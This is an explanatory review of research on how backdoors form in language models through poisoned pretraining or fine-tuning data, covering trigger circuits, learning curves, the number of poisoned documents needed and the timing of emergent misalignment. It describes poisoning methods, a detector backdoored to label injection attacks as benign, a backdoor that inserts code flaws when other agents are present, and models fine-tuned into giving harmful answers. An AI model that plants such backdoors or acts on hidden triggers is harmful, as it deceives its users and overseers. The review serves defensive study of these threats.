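# How trigger circuits form when language models are backdoored by fine-tuning or poisoned data

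## Backdoors, triggers and what the learning curves measure

A backdoor makes a language model show a particular behaviour, called the payload, only when its input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. On other inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like an ordinary one. Standard testing therefore tends to miss the backdoor, since a tester would have to guess the trigger.

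Researchers often use a change of language as the payload so that they can study backdoors without building anything dangerous. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models on English web text in which a small share of the passages have three unusual words inserted after a few dozen words and then continue in German. In one example, an English text about "brewers which brew" continues after the three words with "Heißgetränke wie Kaffee" (hot drinks such as coffee). After training on enough of these passages, a model continues English text in German if the three words appear and in English otherwise.

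A poisoned example is a passage that pairs the trigger with the payload, and clean data is training text that contains neither. Other experiments use gibberish or compliance with a harmful request as the payload. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to agree with whatever answer the user suggested when the trigger was present, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. In all these cases, the question is how training installs a rule of the form "if the trigger, then the payload" and what it builds the rule from.

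### How training changes a model

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, most of which sit in matrices called weights. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the training text. Nobody can solve for the best values directly, so the training program makes many small corrections called gradient steps. In each step, it takes a batch of examples, calculates how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly, and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A poisoned example changes the model only through the steps whose batches contain it, and the clean examples in those batches affect the same parameters.

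A backdoor can enter a language model during pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of general text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) worked partly with Pythia, a public family of models. Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model trained for 143,000 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows, on examples chosen to teach a task or a manner of answering. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model in batches of 32 with one pass through the data, so 1,000 examples took about thirty steps.

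Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix W, it trains only an addition, ΔW = BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The dimension they share is the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter adjusts about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used a rank-16 adapter and 25 poisoned examples to install a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The change a backdoor requires can therefore be small, but not arbitrarily small. At rank 8, the same 25 examples produced a backdoor that worked only about half the time.

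Those 25 poisoned examples were mixed with 546 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 4.4 per cent. With 100,000 clean examples, the same 25 would have been a rate of about 0.025 per cent. Much of the older literature reports only rates, so readers can't tell how many poisoned examples were used.

### Why one score is not enough

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the payload. To measure it for the German backdoor, Bouger and colleagues added the trigger to 1,000 held-out English passages, generated 25 more tokens from each, and used a language-identification program to count the German continuations. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves correctly, which here means staying in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model does not produce the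 payload.

A model that always answered in German would have an attack success rate of 100 per cent, but its low clean accuracy would reveal the problem. A model that switched to German in response to any three odd words would score perfectly on both measures, and only near-trigger accuracy would show that it was not responding to the specific trigger.

High attack success and clean accuracy do not show that a model has learned the exact trigger. Lelle's model labelled prompts as benign or as injection attacks (text written to hijack another model's instructions). The trigger was a citation of one particular RFC, a numbered internet standards document, and the payload was the label "benign". With 50 poisoned examples, attack success was 100 per cent and clean accuracy was 95 per cent. But citations of other RFCs, which never appeared in the poisoned examples, also set off the payload 90 to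 96 per cent of the time, so near-trigger accuracy on them was at most 10 per cent. It was 83 per cent on citations of other bodies' standards in the same format. The model had learned something close to "RFC and a number", which is broader than the exact phrase but narrower than technical citations in general.

Near-trigger accuracy shows what the detector inside the model responds to, but it means little unless we know which wrong triggers the experimenter tried. In the Pythia experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, a milder version of the same blurring.

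For gibberish payloads, Souly and colleagues instead measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when each token is harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity can rise gradually, whereas attack success is a tally of yes-or-no verdicts. It can therefore stay at zero while the probability of the payload rises, then jump once that probability is high enough to change what the model writes.

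### What a trigger circuit has to do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at each position. Both add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each position. The model computes the scores for the next token from the last position's list after the final layer. A circuit is a minimal set of these components, with the connections between them, that carries out a specific behaviour.

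Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, point out that every backdoor of this type faces the same computational problem, whatever its payload. The model has to detect the trigger, carry that signal forward, and redirect the output. Take the passage about brewers. The three unusual words occupy several tokens, none of which is the trigger by itself, so some components must combine them and register that the whole phrase is there. That information then has to reach the position from which the model predicts the next token, and survive the layers in between. Finally something has to lower the scores of English words and raise those of German ones. (After the first few German words the job probably gets easier, because the text now contains German and any multilingual model tends to continue in the language it has in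 front of it.)

One part of the model can detect the trigger while another produces the payload, so finding the first may not locate the second. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features on or off had little effect on the output.

Attack success stays near zero until the model does all three jobs at least passably. A detector may therefore already be forming while attack success is flat at the start of training, but have nothing to act on yet.

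### Reuse or a new pathway

On the new-pathway account, training builds a largely separate route from trigger to payload. The idea has roots in work on image and speech classifiers. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) confirmed an earlier finding that triggered inputs activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, and they took this as a sign that backdoors occupy spare capacity. Deleting the most dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy by about four points and cut the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99 per cent to zero, a speech backdoor from 77 to 13 per cent, and a traffic-sign backdoor from 98 to 35 per cent. They then designed an attack that forced clean and backdoor behaviour onto the same neurons, and it evaded the deletion. Evidently a backdoor does not need separate neurons, even though ordinary training had used them in these cases.

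Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, applied a similar account to text. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce toxic text in response to a trigger word, and assumed that the model must form "a new mapping from benign to toxic sentiment". In their smallest models, the trigger was an ordinary positive word, but its internal state became distinct from those of other positive words. This is good evidence that the models formed a new detector for the trigger, but weaker evidence that they formed a new pathway to toxic output, because every account of backdoors includes a new detector.

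On the reuse account, training adds the trigger detector, connects it to behaviour the model can already produce, and does little else. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) state this view most clearly in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They find that the attention heads that matter most for a language-switching trigger overlap with those that matter for ordinary text in the target language, which suggests that the trigger takes over existing circuits. They leave open whether harmful payloads work the same way.

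Research on ordinary fine-tuning, without backdoors, is similarly divided. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on a simple grammatical task (working out which of two named people receives something) strengthened the existing circuit and added components that copied its mechanisms, but produced no new mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that models could already do such tasks before fine-tuning. It reports that new circuits did emerge on mathematical tasks where fine-tuning made a real difference, mainly through changed connections between components. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because new connections between old components are also what we would expect if the model were reusing them. If models reuse existing mechanisms when they already have the relevant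 ability, a backdoor that switches a multilingual model into German should do the same.

*TuCo* (2025) models a fine-tuned transformer as the pretrained circuits plus a set of additional ones. It isolates the contribution of fine-tuning by taking each fine-tuned layer's output and subtracting what the pretrained layer would output for the same input. This difference can be computed however fine-tuning changed the model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning added a whole pathway or a single switch connected to existing circuits.

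What separates the accounts is what they lead one to expect:

| | Reuse account | New-pathway account |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Few gradient steps, since only the detector and its connection are new | More steps, since a route to the payload must form too |
| Poisoned examples | Few, and about as many for any payload the model can already produce | More, and rising with the complexity of the payload |
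| Overlap with existing components | High where the signal reaches the output, so removing those parts harms normal abilities | Low, so removing the route leaves normal abilities mostly intact |

The expectations about speed and numbers are loose, because neither account includes a threshold for "few", and a short new pathway might also form quickly. Souly and colleagues found that roughly 250 poisoned documents sufficed in models of very different sizes. This is consistent with reuse, but it does not exclude a small new pathway that takes about as many documents to form at any model size. Overlap is the sharper test, although the result can depend on the unit of comparison. One attention head may carry two unrelated signals, and a count of shared heads would miss that.

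A trigger circuit can combine new and reused parts. In the French-switching backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced, the signal passes through the middle layers in a form that tests for French do not detect, which looks like a new route. It then reaches a final-layer MLP that also handles ordinary French, which looks like reuse.

### Two curves, two meanings of "abrupt"

A learning curve shows how a measure of the backdoor, such as attack success, changes during a single training run. The horizontal axis shows either gradient steps or the number of poisoned examples the model has seen so far. Souly and colleagues drew learning curves for pretraining by testing their models at intervals during training. A dose-response curve compares finished runs. Each point shows the final attack success of a separate model trained with a different number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues present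 their fine-tuning results this way, with five runs for each setting.

Both graphs are easy to confuse because both can have "poisoned examples" on the horizontal axis. If 500 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a pretraining run, the model has seen 250 of them by the halfway point. It is not equivalent to a finished model that saw 250 in total, because it has had only half of its clean training. In the Pythia experiments, a fully poisoned batch delivers 1,024 poisoned sequences in one step, so a backdoor can look much faster when plotted against steps than against poisoned examples.

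An abrupt learning curve means the behaviour appeared within a short stretch of one run. An abrupt dose-response curve means a few extra poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked at the end of training. Neither implies the other. If every run jumps suddenly but the number of poisoned examples needed varies by chance between runs, the average over many runs can rise smoothly with the dose. Alternatively, each run might improve slowly, even though 20 poisoned examples are always too few and 25 are always enough.

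Lelle's results show how easily a sparsely sampled dose-response curve can mislead. With one run at each number of poisoned examples, attack success went from 2 per cent at 10 examples to 100 per cent at 25, which looks like a threshold. Lelle then trained three models at every number from 15 to 24, each with a different random seed, which determined the starting values, the data order and the choice of examples to poison. Average success rose gradually from 31 per cent to 94 per cent, with one dip. The models trained on 15 poisoned examples had each partly learned the backdoor, so the trigger worked on some test prompts and not on others. The standard deviation across those three runs was only about 9 percentage points, whereas a mixture of total successes and total failures would have given nearly 50 or more.

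## How quickly triggered behaviour appears within a training run

A backdoor can start to work within about four gradient steps. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from three points in its original pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. They trained each copy on ten more batches in which every sequence contained the trigger followed by German, and measured attack success during this training, with three random seeds per copy. All three copies reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, with no visible difference between them, even though the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

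Four batches of 1,024 sequences come to 4,096 poisoned sequences. In each one, the experimenters put the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, so the model saw up to 1.2 million tokens of triggered German before the backdoor worked well. In a fine-tuning run with batches of 32, four steps would cover only 128 examples. And if someone scatters 250 poisoned documents at random through a long pretraining run, they land in nearly 250 different batches, which is far fewer examples than in the Pythia experiment but some sixty times as many updates. (Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates matters in its own right.)

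The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Pretraining schedules lower it over time, so the earliest copy would normally have taken the largest steps, which could have skewed the comparison between copies. Souly and colleagues therefore gave all three copies the low rate that the original schedule had reached by step 142,000. When they repeated the experiment with each copy's own rate, the backdoor took roughly the same number of batches to appear, although success was noisier in the earliest copy.

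The reuse account predicts this speed, but the evidence would be stronger with a slow case for comparison. By batch 35,000 the model had trained on about 73 billion tokens, so even the earliest copy could probably write some German. A copy from the first few hundred steps, or a payload that the model could not yet produce, would have tested whether existing ability makes the backdoor quick to learn. The curves also have too few points to show whether success rose smoothly, because success can only be measured after each gradient step and the rise takes only four steps.

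Clean accuracy held up even though the ten batches contained no clean sequences. This is probably because about 1,700 of the 2,048 tokens in each poisoned sequence were ordinary text, so every update that trained the model to produce German after the trigger also trained it to continue text normally elsewhere.

Without that contrast, a model can train for a long time without learning the triggered behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and every prompt contained a particular name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, with or without the name. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, the model answered in German for 72 per cent of prompts with the name. The extra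 data also required longer training, but repeating the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps still gave zero. This kind of poisoning is unusual because the payload, answering in German, never appears in the training data. Still, the result means that the number of steps cannot by itself determine when a backdoor appears.

### An older dispute about which comes first

In earlier work on image classifiers, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that a model learns the trigger before its main task. The researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a tenth of the training images poisoned, and repeated this for nine different attacks. In every case the average loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two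 passes through the data. It tended to fall fastest for the attacks with the highest final success rates.

Their explanation is that a backdoor is easy to learn. Telling a cat from a dog takes many features, none of them fully reliable, whereas the attacker's trigger is a single cue that always predicts the same label. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can't avoid this, because a trigger that was hard to learn would need many more poisoned examples. They use this to build a defence that picks out the examples with the lowest loss early in training, then trains the model to unlearn them.

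A year later, Zhu, Qin and colleagues reported the opposite order in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned some of the training reviews. Testing at regular intervals, they saw accuracy on clean reviews rise before attack success did. They concluded that fine-tuning starts with a "moderate-fitting" stage, in which the model learns mainly the task, followed by an overfitting stage, in which it also learns the trigger.

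The gap between the stages was wide enough for stopping training early to serve as a defence. With an inserted sentence as the trigger, one pass through the data gave 91 per cent clean accuracy and 35 per cent attack success. Two passes gave 93 and 87 per cent, and ten passes gave 95 and nearly 100 per cent. Restricting how much of the model could change also worked. In one set-up, narrowing the training bottleneck from 32 dimensions to 4 cut attack success from 97 to 8 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

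Zhu and colleagues noticed the conflict with Li and colleagues and suggested that pretraining explained it. The image classifier had started from untrained weights, so it had to learn what animals and vehicles look like, while the trigger was easy to learn. RoBERTa already had most of what it needed to judge a film review. To test this, they took an image classifier pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs and fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate. When the trigger was a small patch, the classifier learned mostly the main task for the first few epochs, as RoBERTa had. But it still learned the backdoor under a low learning rate and short training when the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole image.

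How quickly triggered behaviour appears therefore depends on pretraining and the kind of trigger, and probably also on how often the trigger occurs in the training data. Zhu and colleagues also mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles to be sorted by topic, with no backdoor. After one epoch, the model's accuracy was within about one point of its final level on reviews but nine points below it on news. The less common task lagged much as triggered behaviour does, which suggests that some of the delay comes from rarity. None of these results has error bars.

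Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, froze the same language model, RoBERTa, and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time, using film reviews of which 5 per cent were poisoned. On the lower layers, the classifier fitted the poisoned reviews within 300 steps, by which time it had been trained on about 480 of them. Its loss on clean reviews stayed high, because the meaning of a review only becomes readable in higher layers. The lower layers are almost certain to suffice when the trigger is a single odd word, since the lowest layers still largely record which words are present. It is more surprising that they also sufficed when the trigger was a style of writing.

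| Experiment | State of the model at the start | Measure | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, images | Untrained | Loss on training images | Trigger |
| Zhu and colleagues, film reviews | Pretrained | Accuracy and attack success on test reviews | Main task |
| Zhu and colleagues, images | Pretrained, low learning rate | Accuracy and attack success on test images | Main task, for a patch trigger |
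| Tang and colleagues, film reviews | New classifier on frozen lower layers | Loss on reviews | Trigger |

The experimental results are more consistent than the conclusions drawn from them. Models tend to learn first whichever task needs the smaller change to the features already available. An untrained image classifier learns the patch first, whereas a pretrained language model first learns the sentiment of a review. A classifier that can read only the lower layers of the same language model learns the trigger first. This pattern fits the reuse account fairly well, at least for speed. The question of which task comes first hardly arises in the Pythia experiment, because the main task was predicting ordinary text, which the model had already been learning for tens of thousands of steps.

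The measures also differ, which may exaggerate the delay that Zhu and colleagues saw. Their classifier outputs whichever label scores higher. Suppose that a negative review contributes 4 points towards "negative" and a half-learned trigger contributes 3 points towards "positive". The output is still "negative", so the attack success rate doesn't reflect the partial learning. Learning the main task well makes this worse, because it strengthens the evidence that the trigger has to overcome. When Zhu and colleagues plotted the model's internal features at an early test point, triggered negative reviews lay almost on top of ordinary negative ones, which is some evidence that the measure doesn't explain the whole delay. But such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which could easily hide a modest trigger signal.

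### How a steady change can look like a jump

The same problem affects language models that generate text, and an example shows how large it can be. Suppose that after the trigger a model can produce only a German word or an English one. If the German word has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the two words are equally likely. Suppose also that training raises the log-odds steadily, by exactly 0.1 per gradient step, from −6 to +6 over 120 steps.

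A tester can pick the model's next word by sampling, which draws a word at random according to the model's probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word.

| Gradient step | Log-odds of German | Success with sampling | Success with greedy decoding | Loss on the German word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0% | 6.00 |
| 20 | −4 | 1.8% | 0% | 4.02 |
| 40 | −2 | 11.9% | 0% | 2.13 |
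| 59 | −0.1 | 47.5% | 0% | 0.74 |
| 61 | +0.1 | 52.5% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 80 | +2 | 88.1% | 100% | 0.13 |
| 100 | +4 | 98.2% | 100% | 0.02 |
| 120 | +6 | 99.8% | 100% | 0.00 |

With sampling, the success rate follows an S-curve. It stays below 10 per cent for the first 38 steps, climbs to 90 per cent over the next 44, and then levels off. With greedy decoding, the success rate jumps from zero to 100 per cent at step 60, when the log-odds cross zero, even though that step changes the model no more than any other.

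Longer payloads make the sampled curve steeper. If success requires ten such choices in a row to be German, and the choices are independent, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent starts much later and takes 32 steps instead of 44. (In real text the choices aren't independent, because one German word makes the next more likely.) Variety among the test prompts makes the greedy curve less steep. If the prompts shift the log-odds of German by amounts spread evenly between −2 and +2, greedy success rises in a straight line over 40 steps. How sharp the jump looks therefore depends partly on how similar the prompts are, which has nothing to do with how the circuit formed.

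So a jump in attack success does not show that a circuit formed suddenly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) recall that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Many of those abilities improved gradually when measured on a smooth scale. Rao and colleagues add that some behaviours have no good smooth scale. For instance, researchers usually have another language model judge whether each answer is harmful, then count the verdicts.

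The payloads in most backdoor experiments are easier to measure. If the payload is a switch to German, one can record the log-odds of a German first word on triggered prompts and subtract the log-odds on the same prompts without the trigger. Loss on held-out triggered text is also a continuous measure, but it can make steady change look uneven. In the table, the loss falls by almost 4 units in the first 40 steps and by about 0.1 in the last 40, while the log-odds rise at a constant rate throughout. Some of the early drop that Li and colleagues saw in the loss on poisoned images could likewise reflect a steady change in log-odds.

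Some sudden transitions are real, however. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only later, often abruptly, begins to get new ones right. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes ten tiny models, identical except for their random seeds, that learned to add numbers modulo 10. Accuracy on held-out sums stayed near chance and then rose sharply at an epoch between about 320 and 760, depending on the seed. The loss on those sums stayed at about 2.30, the value for guessing among ten digits, and then also changed abruptly, falling sharply. Greedy scoring can't explain the sudden drop in loss, because any gain in the probability of the right answer lowers the loss.

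Grokking research also has a more direct measure. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) notes that earlier researchers identified the circuit that performs the addition and proposed tracking its formation to measure progress. For a backdoor, researchers could track the parts of the trigger circuit separately through training. At each checkpoint, they could test how well a simple classifier detects the trigger from each layer. They could also copy the internal state from a triggered prompt into an untriggered one and measure how much the log-odds of the payload change. If the classifier could detect the trigger long before copying the state had any effect, training would have built the part of the circuit that detects the trigger before the part that connects it to the payload.

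### The transition in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is one of the best-known reported examples of sudden change during fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. There is usually no trigger, so the phenomenon can reveal little about how a detector forms. It is still relevant to the payload, because it shows how quickly a few thousand examples can shift a model into a broad pattern of behaviour that the examples do not explicitly show.

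In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Part of their evidence came from the path the adapter's parameters took through training. At each step, they measured the cosine of the angle between two directions, one pointing to the parameters' position a few steps earlier and the other to their position a few steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back, so a spike marks a sharp turn.

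Rao and colleagues repeated this with a 14-billion-parameter model and 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They too found a sudden spike, near step 200, or after roughly 1,600 examples by their figures. But it did not coincide with the rise in harmful answers, and it did not recur when they trained the same model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. One weakness of their comparison is that the spike comes from a rank-1 adapter, while the harmful-answer rates come from runs with a larger, rank-32 adapter. Still, if the turn in the parameters marked the moment when misalignment forms, it would probably appear more reliably.

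Rao and colleagues also found an abrupt change that was an artefact of answer length in the training data. A misaligned model appeared to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, provide the broadest data on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps of 128 examples, with two seeds each, and compared every checkpoint with a counterpart trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. The last checkpoint without a significant difference was step 8 with both seeds in DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model. In Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Across all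 the affected runs, models had acquired on average 93 per cent of the coding skill by that checkpoint, so they mostly learned the narrow task before the broad change appeared.

Here "without a significant difference" depends on a threshold, much as greedy decoding does. A gap that widens steadily from the first step will eventually become statistically significant, but later if the gap is small or the scores are noisy. For example, misalignment in the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed to appear only after step 36, but the difference was barely significant even at the end of training, so the late date may reflect noise more than a late change in the model. The best evidence of a real change in slope comes from one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, whose average alignment score stayed level with its counterpart's until step 8 and then fell steeply. Because this score is an average on a ten-point scale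 rather than a count of yes-or-no verdicts, the drop is harder to explain as a threshold effect, though it comes from a single run.

The order also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, on average less than 40 per cent of the way through training, and no checkpoint had learned most of the medical task while staying aligned. They attribute this to bad medical advice already being close in meaning to the harms covered by the test questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise found only a slight lead for the narrow behaviour, with scores on a test for vulnerable code rising above baseline shortly before scores on tests for broader misbehaviour. In the same study, training models to imitate example answers produced misalignment in far fewer steps than reinforcement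 learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for some of them.

### Triggers that never appeared in training

A model may memorise its trained triggers or infer a rule that also covers new ones. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) uses the term "inductive backdoor" for a backdoor in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training data. Inductive backdoors are a natural place to look for a counterpart to grokking, if one exists. A model might memorise the trained triggers early and begin to respond to untrained ones only much later, once it has learned what the triggers have in common.

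One could test when a trigger detector becomes general by plotting two learning curves from the same run, one for trained triggers and one for triggers held out of training. If the curves rose together, the detector would have been general from the start. If the held-out curve stayed flat at first and rose later, on a continuous measure and in several seeds, that would be good evidence that a new, more general detector had replaced or joined the memorised one.

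*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) shows that this kind of inference happens, but not when. The trigger is any sign that the model is working alongside other AI agents, and the payload is a security flaw in the model's code. The researchers trained one model on a narrow set of signs and another on a broad set, leaving five types of sign out of both sets. On these held-out types, the broadly trained model inserted flaws 98 per cent of the time by one automatic check and 66 per cent by another, while the narrowly trained model did so 18.5 per cent of the time. Runs with a second seed and a different base model gave 100 per cent on the held-out types and zero when the prompt suggested a single agent. The broad training set was also larger, so the advantage could come from the variety of signs or from the number of examples. All these scores are for finished models, so the ability to recognise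 new signs could have appeared gradually, suddenly, or at the same time as the ability to recognise the trained ones.

Even if the training data has no variety, a detector can also respond to triggers it wasn't trained on, as Lelle's did with other RFC citations. Those citations differ from the trained one only in the number, but different signs of a multi-agent system may have no words in common, so a detector that covers them has to use something closer to their meaning.

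## Experiments on how many poisoned documents are needed

Researchers used to express the number of poisoned examples needed to install a backdoor as a percentage of the training data. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data was enough to install backdoors with several different payloads. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so a fixed percentage was also a fixed amount of poisoned data, and they could not tell from the results whether the percentage or the amount mattered.

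Developers train larger models on more text, so it makes a large difference in practice whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1 per cent of the data, a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens would require about 7,000 poisoned documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would require about 155,000. If an attacker needed a fixed number of documents, the same number would be enough for both models.

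Souly and colleagues report that Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make T5, an older Google model, treat arbitrary phrases as negative. None of the fine-tuning studies that Souly and colleagues review, including this one, tested how success changed with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. But larger models are also trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, so it was unclear which effect would be stronger.

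### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model introduced in a 2022 study that found it to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, with the same three numbers of poisoned documents. This made 24 configurations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

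The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, probably because the models' own tokenizer splits gibberish into smaller pieces. Experimenters can measure gibberish during pretraining, whereas compliance with harmful requests would not work as a payload at this stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will comply with or without a trigger.

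At an average of 1,680 tokens, 250 documents come to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how thinly that spreads.

| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.00105% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
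| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The experimenters tested each model by having it continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. With 100 poisoned documents, no model acquired the backdoor. With 250, models of every size did, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, well above the 50 that counted as success. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the poison worked at least as well on it.

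The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published the learning curves. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger began to climb at 20 to 25 per cent of the way through training in all four model sizes, after roughly 100 to 125 of the documents. With 250, the climb began after roughly 110 to 190 documents, at about 45 per cent of training for the 2-billion-parameter model, 55 to 60 per cent for the two largest, and 75 per cent for the smallest, which also ended with the weakest backdoor. This slightly later start, counted in documents, may reflect mild dilution, since the gaps between poisoned documents were twice as wide, or noise from having only three seeds.

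The failure at 100 documents fits these curves, because those runs ended at about the point where the backdoor was starting to form in the others. Because only three doses were tested, the required number could lie anywhere between 100 and 250. If it were just over 100 for the smallest model and just under 250 for the largest, it would have grown 2.5-fold while the training text grew nearly 22-fold, or roughly as the 0.3 power of the amount of text. If that trend continued, a corpus a hundred times larger again would require about 1,000 documents instead of 250. The learning curves are evidence against such a trend, because the backdoor appeared no later in the largest model than in the smallest. Still, "near-constant" describes only the range tested, and a slow increase would be hard to distinguish from none.

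### Separating model size from clean data

In the main comparison, model size and the amount of clean data grow together, so the number of poisoned documents needed could look constant by coincidence. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a 13-billion-parameter model might need far fewer poisoned documents than a small one trained on the same text. Additional clean text, however, might weaken a backdoor considerably. If these two effects cancelled, the required number would stay the same across the comparison even though the poisoning rate mattered a great deal, but it would change for a small model trained on a very large corpus.

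The runs with half and double the text test the effect of the amount of clean data separately from model size. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20, 40 or 80 billion. In Anthropic's charts, this fourfold change in clean data made no visible difference to either model. The backdoor starts to work after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and roughly 100 to 200 in the larger one.

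These runs also allow a rough comparison between model sizes at similar amounts of training text. The smaller model with double text and the larger model with half text were trained on 24 and 20 billion tokens, but the larger has more than three times as many parameters. It seems to have needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the attack could therefore become modestly easier as models grow and modestly harder as clean text dilutes the poison, with the two effects offsetting each other. Souly and colleagues allow for this. A large effect from dilution is hard to reconcile with the fourfold test, though nobody ran that test on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

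### Changing the poisoning rate directly

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload because it disrupts the model's normal output. Souly and colleagues therefore ran a second set of pretraining experiments in which the trigger was meant to make the model switch to German, so that one kind of fluent text replaced another. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point for 300 steps, with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the sequences poisoned.

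They plotted attack success against the number of poisoned sequences the model had seen so far, and the points from different poisoning rates fell on top of one another. At 1,024 sequences per step, a run at 5 per cent gets through 300 poisoned sequences in about six steps. A run at 0.1 per cent takes all 300 steps to see the same number, with fifty times as much text along the way. Yet the models were about equally likely to switch to German after equal numbers of poisoned sequences. (Packing many poisoned sequences into the same batch did raise the number needed.)

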